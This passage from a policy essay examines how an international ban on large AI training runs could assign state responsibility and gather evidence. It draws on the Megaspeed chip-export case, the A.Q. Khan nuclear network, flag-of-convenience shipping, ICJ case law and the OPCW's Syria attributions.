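Protecting whistleblowers is harder when several countries are involved. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive forbids retaliation against workers who report certain breaches of EU law. It would protect a researcher in France who reported a prohibited training run only if the prohibition were part of the EU law that the directive covers. If she came from a country outside the EU, the directive also couldn't stop that country from prosecuting her for revealing trade or state secrets, or from putting pressure on her parents there.

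The parties could promise not to prosecute anyone who reports a suspected prohibited run to the verifier in good faith. They could also offer visas to witnesses and their close relatives. A government that had ordered the run might break its promise, so people would still need a way to report anonymously.

The accused state cannot question an anonymous witness, and an anonymous tip may be a false report from a competitor. The verifier should therefore use such tips mainly to decide where to look. If a tip names a building and a start date, inspectors can preserve the logs and check the meters there, and the accused state can challenge what they find without learning who gave the tip.

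### Megaspeed: a company that grew quickly

The nearest real test of these methods is the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, and that American authorities suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The case concerns export controls. No training ban was in force, and the authorities have not accused Megaspeed of taking part in a prohibited run.

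Megaspeed was founded in 2015 as 7Road International. It took its present name in March 2023 and became an official Nvidia cloud partner that November, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). Company records cited in Liang (2026), *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*, show that its assets grew from $32.9 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024. Liang also cites a Bloomberg estimate that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates by November 2025.

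Much of the official timeline comes from the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) and a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026). Huang was Megaspeed's chief executive when American agents visited.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an inquiry into possible export violations |
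| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs open their own inquiry into Megaspeed and several other companies |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed. On June 24, American agents check the company's site and interview Huang. Singapore's police interview her the same day and impound her passport |
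| After the June check | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |
| August 2025 | Huang leaves the company, according to Megaspeed |
| February 2026 | Singapore's police find insufficient evidence of an offense by Huang over the server declarations, but warn her about inaccurate statements and bar her from returning |
| November 16, 2026 | The two American departments publish their account of the case |
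| November 23, 2026 | Commerce blacklists Megaspeed and six other companies |

The US Commerce Department blacklisted the companies because it saw a "significant risk" that they were diverting chips or would do so. The rule does not state that anyone had proved a diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The companies now need a license for all goods and technology covered by American export rules, and officials will normally refuse it.

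Because the affiliates rule was suspended, Commerce had to name each company. It listed Megaspeed's parent, Swiftdata, and several subsidiaries, but not the Australian affiliate. If the rule had been in force, listing Megaspeed would have covered the affiliate automatically, because the affiliate's filings give Singapore-based Megaspeed as its shareholder.

Megaspeed maintains that its business is legitimate and lawful. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the company also said in a November 12 statement that it takes its export obligations "extremely seriously" and has cooperated with American authorities. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and independently check its compliance.

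### Who controls Megaspeed?

According to the share register, Swiftdata has owned all 10 million of Megaspeed's shares since November 2023, so it passes any 50% ownership threshold. Liang found that the two companies have the same sole director and the same corporate secretary. But an interior design firm says it has occupied the unit at Swiftdata's registered address for more than four years, and the firm's co-founder had never heard of Swiftdata.

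Who was in charge is less clear. Huang controlled Megaspeed before transferring her ownership to Swiftdata in late 2023, AsiaOne reports, and company records list her as a director only from March to November of that year. Yet when Singapore's police investigated her in 2025, they described her as chief executive, chairperson and "one of the key controllers", roles that an investigator relying on the list of directors would have missed. The police concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role.

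The filings of the company's foreign affiliates are also poor evidence of who manages them. One 29-year-old man is the only officer listed for the American and Australian affiliates and a director of the units in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The home address he gave is a newsagent's shop in a small town north of Melbourne, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed's links to rural Australian store raise fresh questions in Nvidia scandal* (2026). A woman at the shop who said she was his mother told Reuters that he lived in Shanghai and had nothing to do with the Singapore company. She may not know about his work, but even if she is wrong, he may not manage the affiliates, because companies often appoint directors who have little to do with daily business.

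Financing links Megaspeed to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia, an unnamed source told Reuters. In return, Apex received a claim on some of their assets. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged its entire business, according to a Financial Times report that AsiaOne cites.

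A customer that has paid so much in advance, with the supplier's business as security, could have considerable influence over the supplier. Megaspeed's liabilities in 2024 were also almost as large as its assets, so it depended heavily on other people's money. But the same unnamed source called such prepayments common in the industry, and the right to seize assets after a default does not let a customer run the company. To show that Apex controlled Megaspeed, investigators would need evidence that Apex made decisions for it, such as which chips to buy or which other customers to serve.

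Apex is among the seven companies on the blacklist. Alibaba calls its inclusion "erroneous" and denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips.

Former staff are another lead, though a weak one. The Information's *How SoftBank Quietly Flipped a Megaspeed-Linked Data Center Firm* reports, citing unnamed sources, that a former Megaspeed executive helped lead SkyVault AI, a data center company whose American arm SoftBank bought. Investigators might ask whether Megaspeed and SkyVault shared customers or equipment. But people change jobs, and a shared executive does not show that one company controlled the other.

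If Megaspeed had conducted a prohibited run, its home state under the ultimate-parent test would be Singapore, provided that Swiftdata really has its headquarters there and no other company owns it. If a Chinese company were Swiftdata's ultimate parent, the home state would be China. If an individual owned Swiftdata, the chain of companies would still end in Singapore, so the test would disregard the beneficial owner, whatever that person's nationality.

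### Two inquiries with little shared evidence

Singapore's police suspected that companies had made false declarations when buying servers. The servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether someone had then sent them elsewhere. The companies' own declarations could not establish this, so the police needed records from both ends of the route.

The American and Singaporean inquiries ran in parallel for about four months before Singapore learned of Washington's interest. The Ministry of Home Affairs says it found out on June 24, 2025, the day of the site check. In July the police asked American officials to help them get information from Supermicro, the American server supplier, which the police say had cooperated only to a limited extent. They repeated the request several times from September on, but by November 2026 had still received only limited help.

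Witnesses were also hard to reach. Huang was not based in Singapore, and the police held her passport for eight months to keep her available. The other six people under investigation have not been in Singapore since the inquiry began. If an AI developer's staff left the staff state on the day of an accusation, that state's police would have much the same difficulty reaching them.

In November 2026 Malaysia's government also said it was investigating whether companies had re-exported chips from Malaysia, according to Tang. Megaspeed's rapid growth had begun more than two years earlier.

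Politics may have affected the timing of the American response. Tang reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of being late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to protect relations with China. Neither comment bears on whether Megaspeed broke the law, but a delay gives companies more time to move chips and witnesses more time to leave.

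### What investigators have and have not established

Megaspeed quickly acquired a very large number of Nvidia chips and had business ties to an Alibaba subsidiary. American agents inspected its site, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. These facts are well documented, but the claim that Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China remains an allegation, which China denies. AsiaOne reported that, as of November 25, nobody had found that the company broke the rules.

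Renting computing power to Chinese companies from Malaysia would not itself prove a violation, because American export rules generally did not cover remote access before November 2026. The suspected offense is instead moving the chips. Singapore has charged four people and four companies since February 2025 in cases that include fraud over server purchases, but its inquiry into Megaspeed was still under way in November.

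The suspicion that a government was involved has even less support. Reuters reported that US intelligence officials believed Huang was spying for Beijing. China called this "a groundless accusation, slander and a smear", and Singapore did not investigate her for espionage. Even if the officials were right, that would not prove that the Chinese government had directed Megaspeed's purchases. Under the legal test of state control, investigators would need evidence that the government had directed the conduct in question.

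About two years after the American inquiry began, the public still has no settled account of who controlled Megaspeed, whether any servers left Malaysia for China, or which customers used the rest. Prosecutors may know more than they have published. But the American and Singaporean investigators also had police powers that an international verifier might lack, so the time taken is discouraging for an agreement that gives a suspected state five days to explain itself.

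Under a training ban, investigators would also need usage records and testimony, because even a complete census of Megaspeed's chips would not show what customers had trained on them. The census would have to be very thorough to avoid missing a group as small as the 2,000 chips in the running case. At the MIRI draft's price of about $31,000 per H100, $4.6 billion would buy roughly 147,000 H100s, and 2,000 chips would be less than 1.5% of them. This comparison is rough because Megaspeed's imports also included newer, more expensive hardware.

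## When dispersal leaves no accountable state

Investigators could have complete evidence of who rented the chips, chose the length of the run and paid for it, and still find no state responsible, because no government had broken a commitment. Whether a state is responsible depends on which states have joined the agreement, how carefully they supervised their companies, and how the agreement defines state responsibility.

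The table applies the four views to the running case and three variants. In the running case, no government ordered the run, and none of the five states required anyone to report large computing jobs. Each variant changes one fact. In one, the host never joined the agreement. In another, the parent moved its headquarters to a non-party before the run. In the third, all five states had sound rules and checked the records, but the developer deceived them with forgeries.

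| Who answers, on each view | Running case | Host outside the agreement | Parent moved to a non-party | All careful but deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a state that directed the run | None | None | None | None |
| The host state | Host | **None** | Host | None |
| The home state | Home | Home | **None** | None |
| Every linked state | All five | The other four | The other four | All five must explain and help, but none is at fault |

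In the first row, "none" means only that no state conducted the run. A state may still have failed to prevent it.

The host view fails if the developer uses a host outside the agreement, and the home view fails if the parent moves to a non-party. A list of links is harder to defeat, because the developer would have to put its parent, chip owner, data center, researchers and subsidiary all in non-parties. A developer that could do that would have little reason to spread them across five countries, since one non-party would be enough. The largest gap therefore comes more from incomplete membership than from dispersal.

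### A missing rule, missing proof or a state out of reach

Different problems can leave no state accountable, and they need different remedies. One way to tell them apart is to imagine a judge who has every document and whose rulings every government obeys.

If this judge still finds no breach, the rules have a gap. A treaty binds only its parties, so a host or home state that never joined did not break the ban by allowing the run. It is unsettled whether states have a general duty to prevent harm to other states, and a run that had harmed nobody would probably not breach such a duty.

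The judge would also find no breach by five careful states that the developer had deceived, because states must exercise due diligence, not guarantee the outcome. The judges who advised on seabed mining accepted the same result. This protection is temporary, since each state has to act once it discovers the deception. Even when no state is accountable, the developer's managers may be, because they can still face prosecution.

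Suppose a minister in the home state ordered the run in a private conversation and nobody who was there will talk. The home state conducted the run, but investigators cannot show it. New rules on attribution would do little to fix this lack of evidence, but a protected witness might supply it.

Finally, everyone may know which state is responsible but be unable to hold it accountable. In the MIRI draft, an accused American or Chinese government could block a decision of the two-member Executive Council. The companion text from If Anyone Builds It has a council of 15 that decides most matters by majority, so a great power could lose the vote, but it could also ignore the result. It could not lawfully escape its obligations by withdrawing from the treaty during a 30-day run, because withdrawal takes 12 months' notice.

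### The Khan network

The closest precedent is the nuclear smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment program. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) describes how Khan turned a system for importing nuclear technology into one that sold it to Iran, North Korea and Libya. In the late 1990s Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Each had roughly 100 different components, so the network needed about a million parts, which it decided to make outside Pakistan.

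The main contributions came from at least nine countries. Much of what is known about the prosecutions comes from *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* by Albright and Rietz, who attended the Swiss trial.

| Country | Contribution | What happened to the people involved |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Centrifuge designs that Khan acquired in the 1970s | A court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but the verdict fell on appeal |
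| China | A warhead design, given to Pakistan in the early 1980s | No known prosecution |
| Pakistan | Surplus centrifuges, and Khan's own expertise | Khan received a pardon and spent several years under house arrest |
| Malaysia | Aluminum centrifuge parts from a company called SCOPE | Prosecutors never charged SCOPE's directors |
| Turkey | Centrifuge motors and frequency converters | A case was still open in 2012, with little prospect of success |
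| South Africa | Equipment to feed uranium gas into the centrifuges and withdraw it | Two men received conditional sentences, mostly house arrest |
| Switzerland | Parts and expertise from the engineer Friedrich Tinner and his two sons | All three pleaded guilty |
| Germany | A broker, Gotthard Lerch, and the ship BBC China | Lerch served two years of a five-and-a-half-year sentence |
| United Arab Emirates | The broker B.S.A. Tahir and the shipping hub in Dubai | Malaysia held Tahir for four years without charge |

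Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman, controlled the Dubai company that received and forwarded the Malaysian parts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nonproliferation*. The Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* explains that the network looked for countries with weak export laws and used false end-user documents to get controlled components there.

Many suppliers did not know what they were making. SCOPE's contract covered 14 kinds of component, up to about 15% of the parts the network wanted for Libya, according to Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*. An engineer who saw only those parts might not have recognized that they were for a centrifuge. A cloud provider that supplies a fraction of the chips for a training run could be just as unaware of what it is helping to train.

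### How the network was exposed, and who answered

Western intelligence agencies had watched Khan since the late 1970s. Sanger and Bonner of The New York Times report that the CIA had penetrated the Malaysian factory by 2003. Satellites followed its containers to Dubai, where the network relabeled the contents "used machinery" and loaded them onto the BBC China. On October 4, 2003, the ship made an unscheduled stop at Taranto, Italy, where American and Italian officials had five containers removed, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023). The officials missed Turkish centrifuge parts on the same ship.

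Libya gave up its weapons program that December and identified its suppliers. Police then followed the trail to the South African workshop and found a videotape of Khan's laboratory in Pakistan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. Dispersal had hidden the project, but it also meant evidence from one country could expose people in another.

The dispersal of evidence even saved the Swiss case against the Tinners. They had worked for the CIA, and under American pressure the Swiss government secretly destroyed about 900,000 files of evidence. Prosecutors could rebuild the case because Swiss officials had overlooked some copies and had shared other material with foreign governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The court sentenced Urs Tinner to 50 months and Marco to 41, according to The Express Tribune's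 *Switzerland sentences three AQ Khan network affiliates* (2012). Albright and Rietz give Marco's sentence as 2.4 years, possibly a mistake for 3.4. Neither returned to prison, because of the time they had already spent in custody.

Punishment was rare overall. Albright and Rietz count more than 50 key people in the network, and the Carnegie Endowment (2010) notes that even the masterminds received light punishment. Among states, the buyers fared worst. The IAEA's board found that Libya and Iran had broken their inspection agreements, but no international court ruled on the responsibility of any supplier state. The precedent is discouraging for the running case, where no government is a customer.

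Pakistan's position combined all three problems. Khan ran a government laboratory and sold its surplus machines, so a lawyer could argue that some of these sales were Pakistan's own acts, even if he exceeded his orders. But Pakistan had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the sales could not put it in breach of that treaty. Albright and Rietz conclude that Khan acted without government authority in supplying Iran and Libya, while Albright and Hinderstein report that many experts doubted his claim to have acted alone. Outsiders could not settle the question by interviewing him, because Pakistan let the IAEA submit only written questions.

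The suppliers' governments also differed. Malaysia did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export controls, and was poorly prepared for Khan's offers. South Africa and Turkey belonged to the group but failed to enforce their own controls. A due diligence standard would treat Malaysia more leniently, at least before 2003.

### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, although the United States had first proposed it in September 2003, shortly before the seizure at Taranto. The resolution requires every state to prohibit private parties from making, acquiring or trafficking in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States must also control exports of related materials, including transit, transshipment and brokering services, which Dubai had provided for Khan.

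The council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds every UN member, whatever treaties that member has joined. Pakistan, then an elected member of the council, voted for it.

A government can therefore no longer reply that it never promised to control private trade in these weapons. But the resolution does not specify which state is responsible when a shipment crosses six countries. It calls for "appropriate" and "effective" measures from each state, so it is arguable whether a state complies if it passes a law but has nobody to enforce it. Albright and Hinderstein expected many states to need extensive help.

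A similar resolution on AI training would fill both bold entries in the first table, because the non-party host and the new home state would each have a duty to prevent the run. Any of the five permanent members could veto the resolution, or later veto action against itself. Smaller states might also reasonably object to 15 governments writing a law for everyone.

### Flags of convenience

Shipping companies have long been able to choose which state supervises their ships. A ship takes the nationality of the state that registers it, and on the high seas that state normally has exclusive jurisdiction over it. Some states keep open registers, known as flags of convenience, which accept foreign-owned ships and have often attracted them with lower taxes and lighter rules. According to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have the three largest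 registers, with about 45% of the world's carrying capacity between them. The largest owners are in Greece, China and Japan.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define it. Guinea arrested the *Saiga*, a tanker registered in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and argued that it did not have to recognize the ship's nationality because there was no genuine link. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected this argument in 1999. The judges held that the requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, and that it gives other states no grounds to challenge a registration. A state that suspects poor control can report the facts to the flag state, which must investigate. A 1986 convention would have defined the link more closely, but it never came into force.

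The requirement has therefore done little to stop owners from choosing whichever flag suits them. But it has helped to establish that a state that registers ships has duties as well as fees to collect, and Liberia and the Marshall Islands now have well-regarded registers. A small state can supervise a large foreign-owned fleet if it hires good inspectors and expels bad ships. By analogy, a small home state could supervise a large developer if it wanted to.

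A state that prefers not to investigate is a worse problem. When large registers expelled tankers that had carried sanctioned oil, many owners moved to less careful ones. Around 50 aging tankers in the Russian trade joined the Cook Islands' register in 2024, although the country expected only about NZ$66,000 a year from registration. If states will register tankers for so little money, a developer could probably find a willing state too.

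Strict registers can also leave a ship with no state. In May 2026 media reported that Iran had seized a Barbadian tanker, the *Jin Li*. The *BMSR Press Statement* (2026) replied that the Barbados Maritime Ship Registry had removed the ship from its provisional register eight months earlier because of serious concerns about the owners' documents. Barbados therefore had "no jurisdiction, no standing to intervene", and official databases listed the ship's flag as unknown. Barbados seems to have acted responsibly, but no other state had taken its place.

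Other ships falsely claim a flag. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Major Reform of Ship Registration Process* (2026) reports 529 false flags in the year to April 2026, affecting nearly 40 states. A ship can also change flags during a pursuit. After the tanker *Bella 1* evaded the US Coast Guard in December 2025, its crew painted a Russian flag on the hull, according to UiT's *Interceptions in the high seas*. An AI agreement could prevent a similar switch by fixing the responsible state on the day a training run begins.

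### When a court cannot rule without an absent state

A court may also lack jurisdiction over a responsible state because that state has not consented. The International Court of Justice needs the consent of the states before it. Under the Monetary Gold rule, it also refuses to decide a case if it would first have to rule on the legal position of an absent state.

The rule comes from a 1954 case about gold belonging to Albania's national bank that German forces had taken from Rome in 1943. Britain wanted the gold as payment for the damages Albania owed over the Corfu Channel explosions. Italy claimed it as compensation because Albania had confiscated the assets of the bank, in which Italy had an interest. The judges declined to decide Italy's claim because they would have had to determine, without Albania's consent, whether Albania had wronged Italy.

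In 1995 the same rule blocked Portugal's case against Australia over Australia's treaty with Indonesia on the seabed off East Timor. The court could not assess Australia's conduct without first deciding whether Indonesia had been entitled to make the treaty, and Indonesia was not a party to the case. But in 1992 the court had let Nauru sue Australia alone over phosphate mining, even though Britain and New Zealand had shared in governing the island, because it could judge Australia's conduct without first judging theirs.

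In the running case, the rule would mainly obstruct claims of complicity. If the home government ordered the run and then refused to appear, a court could not easily find that the owner state had assisted a wrongful act, because it would first have to find that the home state had committed one. A claim that the host state failed to inspect its data center could still go ahead, because it does not depend on another state's wrongdoing.

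A good reason to give each linked state its own duty is that a complaining state could then pursue whichever government had accepted the court's jurisdiction. The court might still have trouble deciding how much of the loss that government should bear. The Monetary Gold rule would not by itself stop an executive council from considering an absent state's conduct.

### Registering a responsible state

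The parties could forbid any run above 10^22 operations until one of them had registered as the state responsible for it. The draft from If Anyone Builds It already requires a report at that level, including the training code and an estimate of total operations. Adding the responsible state's name and written acceptance would take one more line.

Registration would settle most disputes about subsidiaries, split headquarters and the meaning of "jurisdiction", at least for runs that developers declare. IMO's *Guidelines on the Registration of Ships* (2026) provide a useful checklist. Under them, a register should verify a shipowner's company documents, directors and shareholders, and obtain proof that the ship has left its old register before admitting it permanently. The guidelines are voluntary, but an AI agreement could make similar checks binding.

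It should also define the "genuine link" required between a developer and the state that registers it, a term the law of the sea left undefined for ships. The executives who approve the run might have to be based in the registering state, which would need the legal power to make them stop it and surrender the model. Other parties could object before the run started, which would avoid the problem Guinea had with the *Saiga*. To avoid another *Jin Li*, a state that wanted to drop a developer would remain responsible until the developer had stopped training or another party had accepted it.

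This delays lawful projects and adds paperwork. Under the companion draft, a proposed run is approved if the verifier neither responds nor asks for more time within 30 days, so objections could be raised in the same period.

A developer that plans to break the ban will not register a run of 2 × 10^24 operations. It might register one of 9 × 10^23 and keep going, in which case the registered state would have to explain why it had not noticed. Or it might register nothing, and then registration alone could not identify an accountable state.

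### Making the host answer by default

For unregistered runs, the agreement could hold the state hosting the data center responsible by default. Data centers would have to check a registration number with the verifier before renting out a large cluster, and the host state would have to enforce this rule. A developer would find it harder to forge an entry in the verifier's own list than to forge a document.

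The agreement would have to state the rule expressly, since the *Corfu Channel* judges refused to shift the burden of proof merely because Albania controlled its waters. In a mild version, the host is responsible unless it proves that it took reasonable care. Lost records would then count against the host, which addresses the problem of missing proof. No state would be at fault, however, if every state involved had taken reasonable care but been deceived.

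A strict version would hold even a careful host responsible. That closes the remaining gap among parties, but it is unfair to a host that did everything right and might discourage it from reporting what it found. A fixed payment into a compensation fund, with a large discount for prompt reporting, would be more defensible than sanctions. As an illustration, if the payment were $5 million and checking registrations cost $50,000 a year, the checks would pay for themselves if they reduced the yearly chance of an unregistered run by one percentage point.

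If the developer had spread its chips over 15 countries, the hosts could split the payment in proportion to the computing each supplied. Poor states with new data centers would have the most reason to worry. Some hosts would still turn away foreign customers or refuse to sign the agreement, and a default rule cannot bind a host that doesn't sign.

### Denying chips to non-parties

The usual response to a host outside the agreement is to deny it chips. Under the companion draft, the verifier would normally approve chip transfers between parties and refuse transfers to non-parties. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must cover every country, because an agreement between the United States and China alone would hold only until the next developer caught up, probably within a couple of years. They expect the two countries to attract nearly all other states, partly by offering access to AI infrastructure.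 Denying chips could therefore work mostly by persuading hosts to join.

Denying chips to a host that already had them would work slowly. The 2,000 H100s in the running case would cost about $62 million at the draft's price, and if they lasted five years, they could complete about 60 runs of 30 days. Smugglers would need to bring in only 250 servers to replace them. Denial is better suited to preventing very large clusters than to stopping a run of this size.

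It also misses a developer whose parent has moved to a non-party but whose chips are still in a party's territory. The companion draft's rule on transfers covers selling or moving chips but does not mention renting them by the hour. Under another article, only parties may "own or operate" chips that could lead to superintelligence, but a lawyer could argue that the data center, not its customer, operates the chips. The parties should expressly forbid renting large clusters to developers with a non-party parent. The American remote-access rule already uses a similar test to decide when exporters need a license.

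Denying new chips to non-party states would also harm people who have nothing to do with the ban. Hospitals and universities in those states would lose access to the chips, manufacturers would lose customers, and the excluded governments would have more reason to build their own. If one of them succeeded, the parties would lose both the sales and the leverage. The parties could reduce the harm by letting users in non-party states rent small, monitored clusters abroad. At 40% utilization, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations, which is enough for many medical and scientific models and far below the ban's threshold.

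## Who decides, and on how much proof

A 30-day run may end before anyone finishes judging the evidence against a state. Suppose the complaining state in the running case notifies the host state on day 8, waits the full five days for an explanation, and then asks for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. In the companion draft from If Anyone Builds It, the inspection needs a majority vote of the Executive Council, and the host then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. If the vote takes a day, they arrive on day 15, about when the run passes 10^24 operations. A pause on day 9 would have stopped the run at roughly 6 × 10^23 operations.

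One view is that the parties should settle who is responsible before they respond. A hasty response may punish the wrong country, and a government could use a false alarm to shut down a rival's data center. The opposing view is that they should stop the chips first and argue about blame afterward, because they can lift a mistaken pause but may never find every copy of a finished model.

Scher and colleagues try to avoid the choice by making the procedure fast. They hope a timeline of hours and days will let parties wait for a ruling before taking drastic action. They concede that no agreement can stop a government from acting when it believes its security requires it.

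### Stopping the chips without accusing a state

A pause does not require accusing anyone. Under the companion draft, operators must power off chips if the verifier cannot get enough assurance that the chips are not doing prohibited work. The order applies to a building, and the host state agreed to such orders when it joined. A host that obeys is meeting that commitment, and the other parties can decide later whether it had broken an earlier one.

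The pause should also preserve evidence. Cutting the power erases the chips' memory, so the operator should save a checkpoint and block large transfers out of the building before stopping the job.

At the assumed $2 per chip-hour, a mistaken pause would cost the cluster in the running case $96,000 a day. The companion draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in one country. If each led to a mistaken five-day pause of a similar cluster, the losses would total $9.6 million, which a common fund could repay. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, though, a single idle day would cost $4.8 million, so the verifier should have better evidence before pausing one that large.

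### Countermeasures need a responsible state

Countermeasures are riskier than a pause because they target a government. Article 49 of the UN General Assembly's text lets an injured state take them only against a state responsible for a wrongful act, and only to make that state comply. The injured state may stop performing some obligation it owes the responsible state, but as far as possible in a way that lets it resume later. The International Law Commission regards countermeasures as temporary, and they are no longer justified once they achieve their purpose.

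A state that acts on its own reading of the evidence does so at its own risk, and an honest mistake is no defense. Suppose the complaining state believes that a ministry in the home state ordered the run, and suspends an aviation treaty so that the home state's airlines can no longer land. If the home state had supervised the developer properly, the complaining state has broken the treaty and owes reparation. If the home state did not order the run but supervised the developer badly, it is still a lawful target for countermeasures, but these must be proportionate to the injury, and suspending the treaty may not be.

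On day 9 nobody has yet exceeded 10^24 operations, so the only breach may be failing to report a run above 10^22, which would justify a much milder response.

The law is also unsettled on who may take countermeasures. In 2000 the Commission provisionally endorsed countermeasures by states that had not themselves been injured, but it retreated after a few influential governments objected. This problem may not arise with a training ban, because the Commission treats a breach of a disarmament treaty as an injury to every party, and a limit on training works in much the same way.

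Some responses need no proof of responsibility. A government can usually expel diplomats or stop selling chips on suspicion alone, because doing so breaks no obligation.

### "Fully conclusive" evidence and "reasonable grounds"

The strictest standard comes from the *Bosnian Genocide* case. According to Opinio Juris (2026), the judges required "fully conclusive" evidence of genocide. Where the evidence of genocidal intent was circumstantial, that intent had to be the only reasonable inference. For the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, the court required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

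The International Court of Justice applied the same standard in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), decided on November 19. The court held, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, in 2017. *World court finds Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya population* (van den Berg and Deutsch, 2026) reports that no state had lost such a case before.

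The vote suggests that judges can disagree even under a high standard of proof. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), all six dissenting judges accepted that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations. They dissented because forced displacement or collective punishment could also explain the attacks. The judges also voted 14 to one to reject The Gambia's charge that Myanmar had publicly urged private citizens to take part in genocide.

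Fact-finding bodies usually work to a lower standard. They require "reasonable grounds" to believe that something happened, meaning sufficient and reliable information, though some doubt may remain. A UN mission applied this standard to Myanmar. Van den Berg reports that Myanmar's lawyers called the mission biased and said its conclusions fell short of the proof required for genocide.

The judges partly agreed about the standard but still used the mission's work. They treated its findings with some caution but considered its methods rigorous, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026). They gave considerable weight to evidence that a second UN body had collected to the standard of a criminal trial. Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment", according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's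 genocide ruling unfair* (2026).

The table applies the two standards to the running case by inference.

| Allegation | Probably enough for reasonable grounds | What fully conclusive proof would add |
|---|---|---|
| The run passed 10^24 operations | A bill for 1.44 million chip-hours, and readings showing that the chips were training | Checkpoints or copied traffic that rule out low utilization and a series of smaller models |
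| The host state failed to supervise | No reporting rule, and a warning that officials ignored | Proof that officials received the warning in time to act, and understood it |
| The home state ordered the run | Ministry money in the subsidiary's account, and a credible witness to the order | The order itself, or records that leave no other reasonable explanation |

The last row is the hardest. Ministry money could be an ordinary research grant, and a witness may have misunderstood a conversation. Under the strict standard, the home state would only have to show that a commercial motive was also a reasonable explanation.

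A court would probably not apply the strict standard to every row, because graver charges require more certainty. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic argues on EJIL: Talk! that the requirement of "fully conclusive" proof would extend beyond genocide to war crimes and crimes against humanity. If the parties regard large training runs as a threat to human survival, an accusation that a government secretly ordered one might also require such proof, but an accusation that it lacked a reporting rule would not.

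The companion draft removes the issue that divided the judges in the Myanmar case. It presumes that any unauthorized training above the limits aims at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer or the ministry intended. But the complaining state would still have to prove everything else, because the International Court of Justice puts the burden of proof on the state that brings the claim. Just Security points out that the accused state can win without producing any evidence if the other side's evidence is too weak.

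The court also took seven years to decide the Myanmar case (Amos 2026, *The Court Finally Said the Word*). At that pace, it could settle compensation and the historical record, but only long after anyone could have stopped the run.

### How investigators separated use from blame in Syria

The investigation of chemical attacks in Syria's civil war is the best precedent for finding a violation first and assigning blame later. In 2014 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, set up a Fact-Finding Mission. The mission could establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but it had no mandate to say who had used them (Al-Bab, 2020).

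In August 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created a Joint Investigative Mechanism with the OPCW to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Over two years the investigators blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and the armed group Islamic State for two. The most serious of the six was the April 2017 sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, which they attributed to the government.

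Russia, Syria's ally, ended the mechanism by vetoing three extensions. It vetoed the first on October 24, 2017, two days before the Khan Shaykhun report, and the second on November 16. Eleven of the council's 15 members had voted for each. On November 17, Russia vetoed a 30-day extension that 12 members supported. It objected that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun.

Supporters of attribution then turned to the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, none of which has a veto. In June 2018 the parties voted 82 to 24 to have OPCW staff identify the perpetrators. Russia and Syria argued that only the Security Council could assign blame. The new Investigation and Identification Team began work a year later and has published five reports.

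| Attack | Report | Whom the team identified | Time from attack to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, March 2017 | April 2020 | Syrian air force | 3 years |
| Saraqib, February 2018 | April 2021 | Syrian air force | 3 years, 2 months |
| Douma, April 2018 | January 2023 | Syrian air force | 4 years, 9 months |
| Marea, September 2015 | February 2024 | Islamic State | 8 years, 5 months |
| Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | January 2026 | Syrian air force | 9 years, 3 months |

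The delays are partly due to the team's late start. But even counting from June 2019, its first report took about ten months, ten times as long as the training run in the running case.

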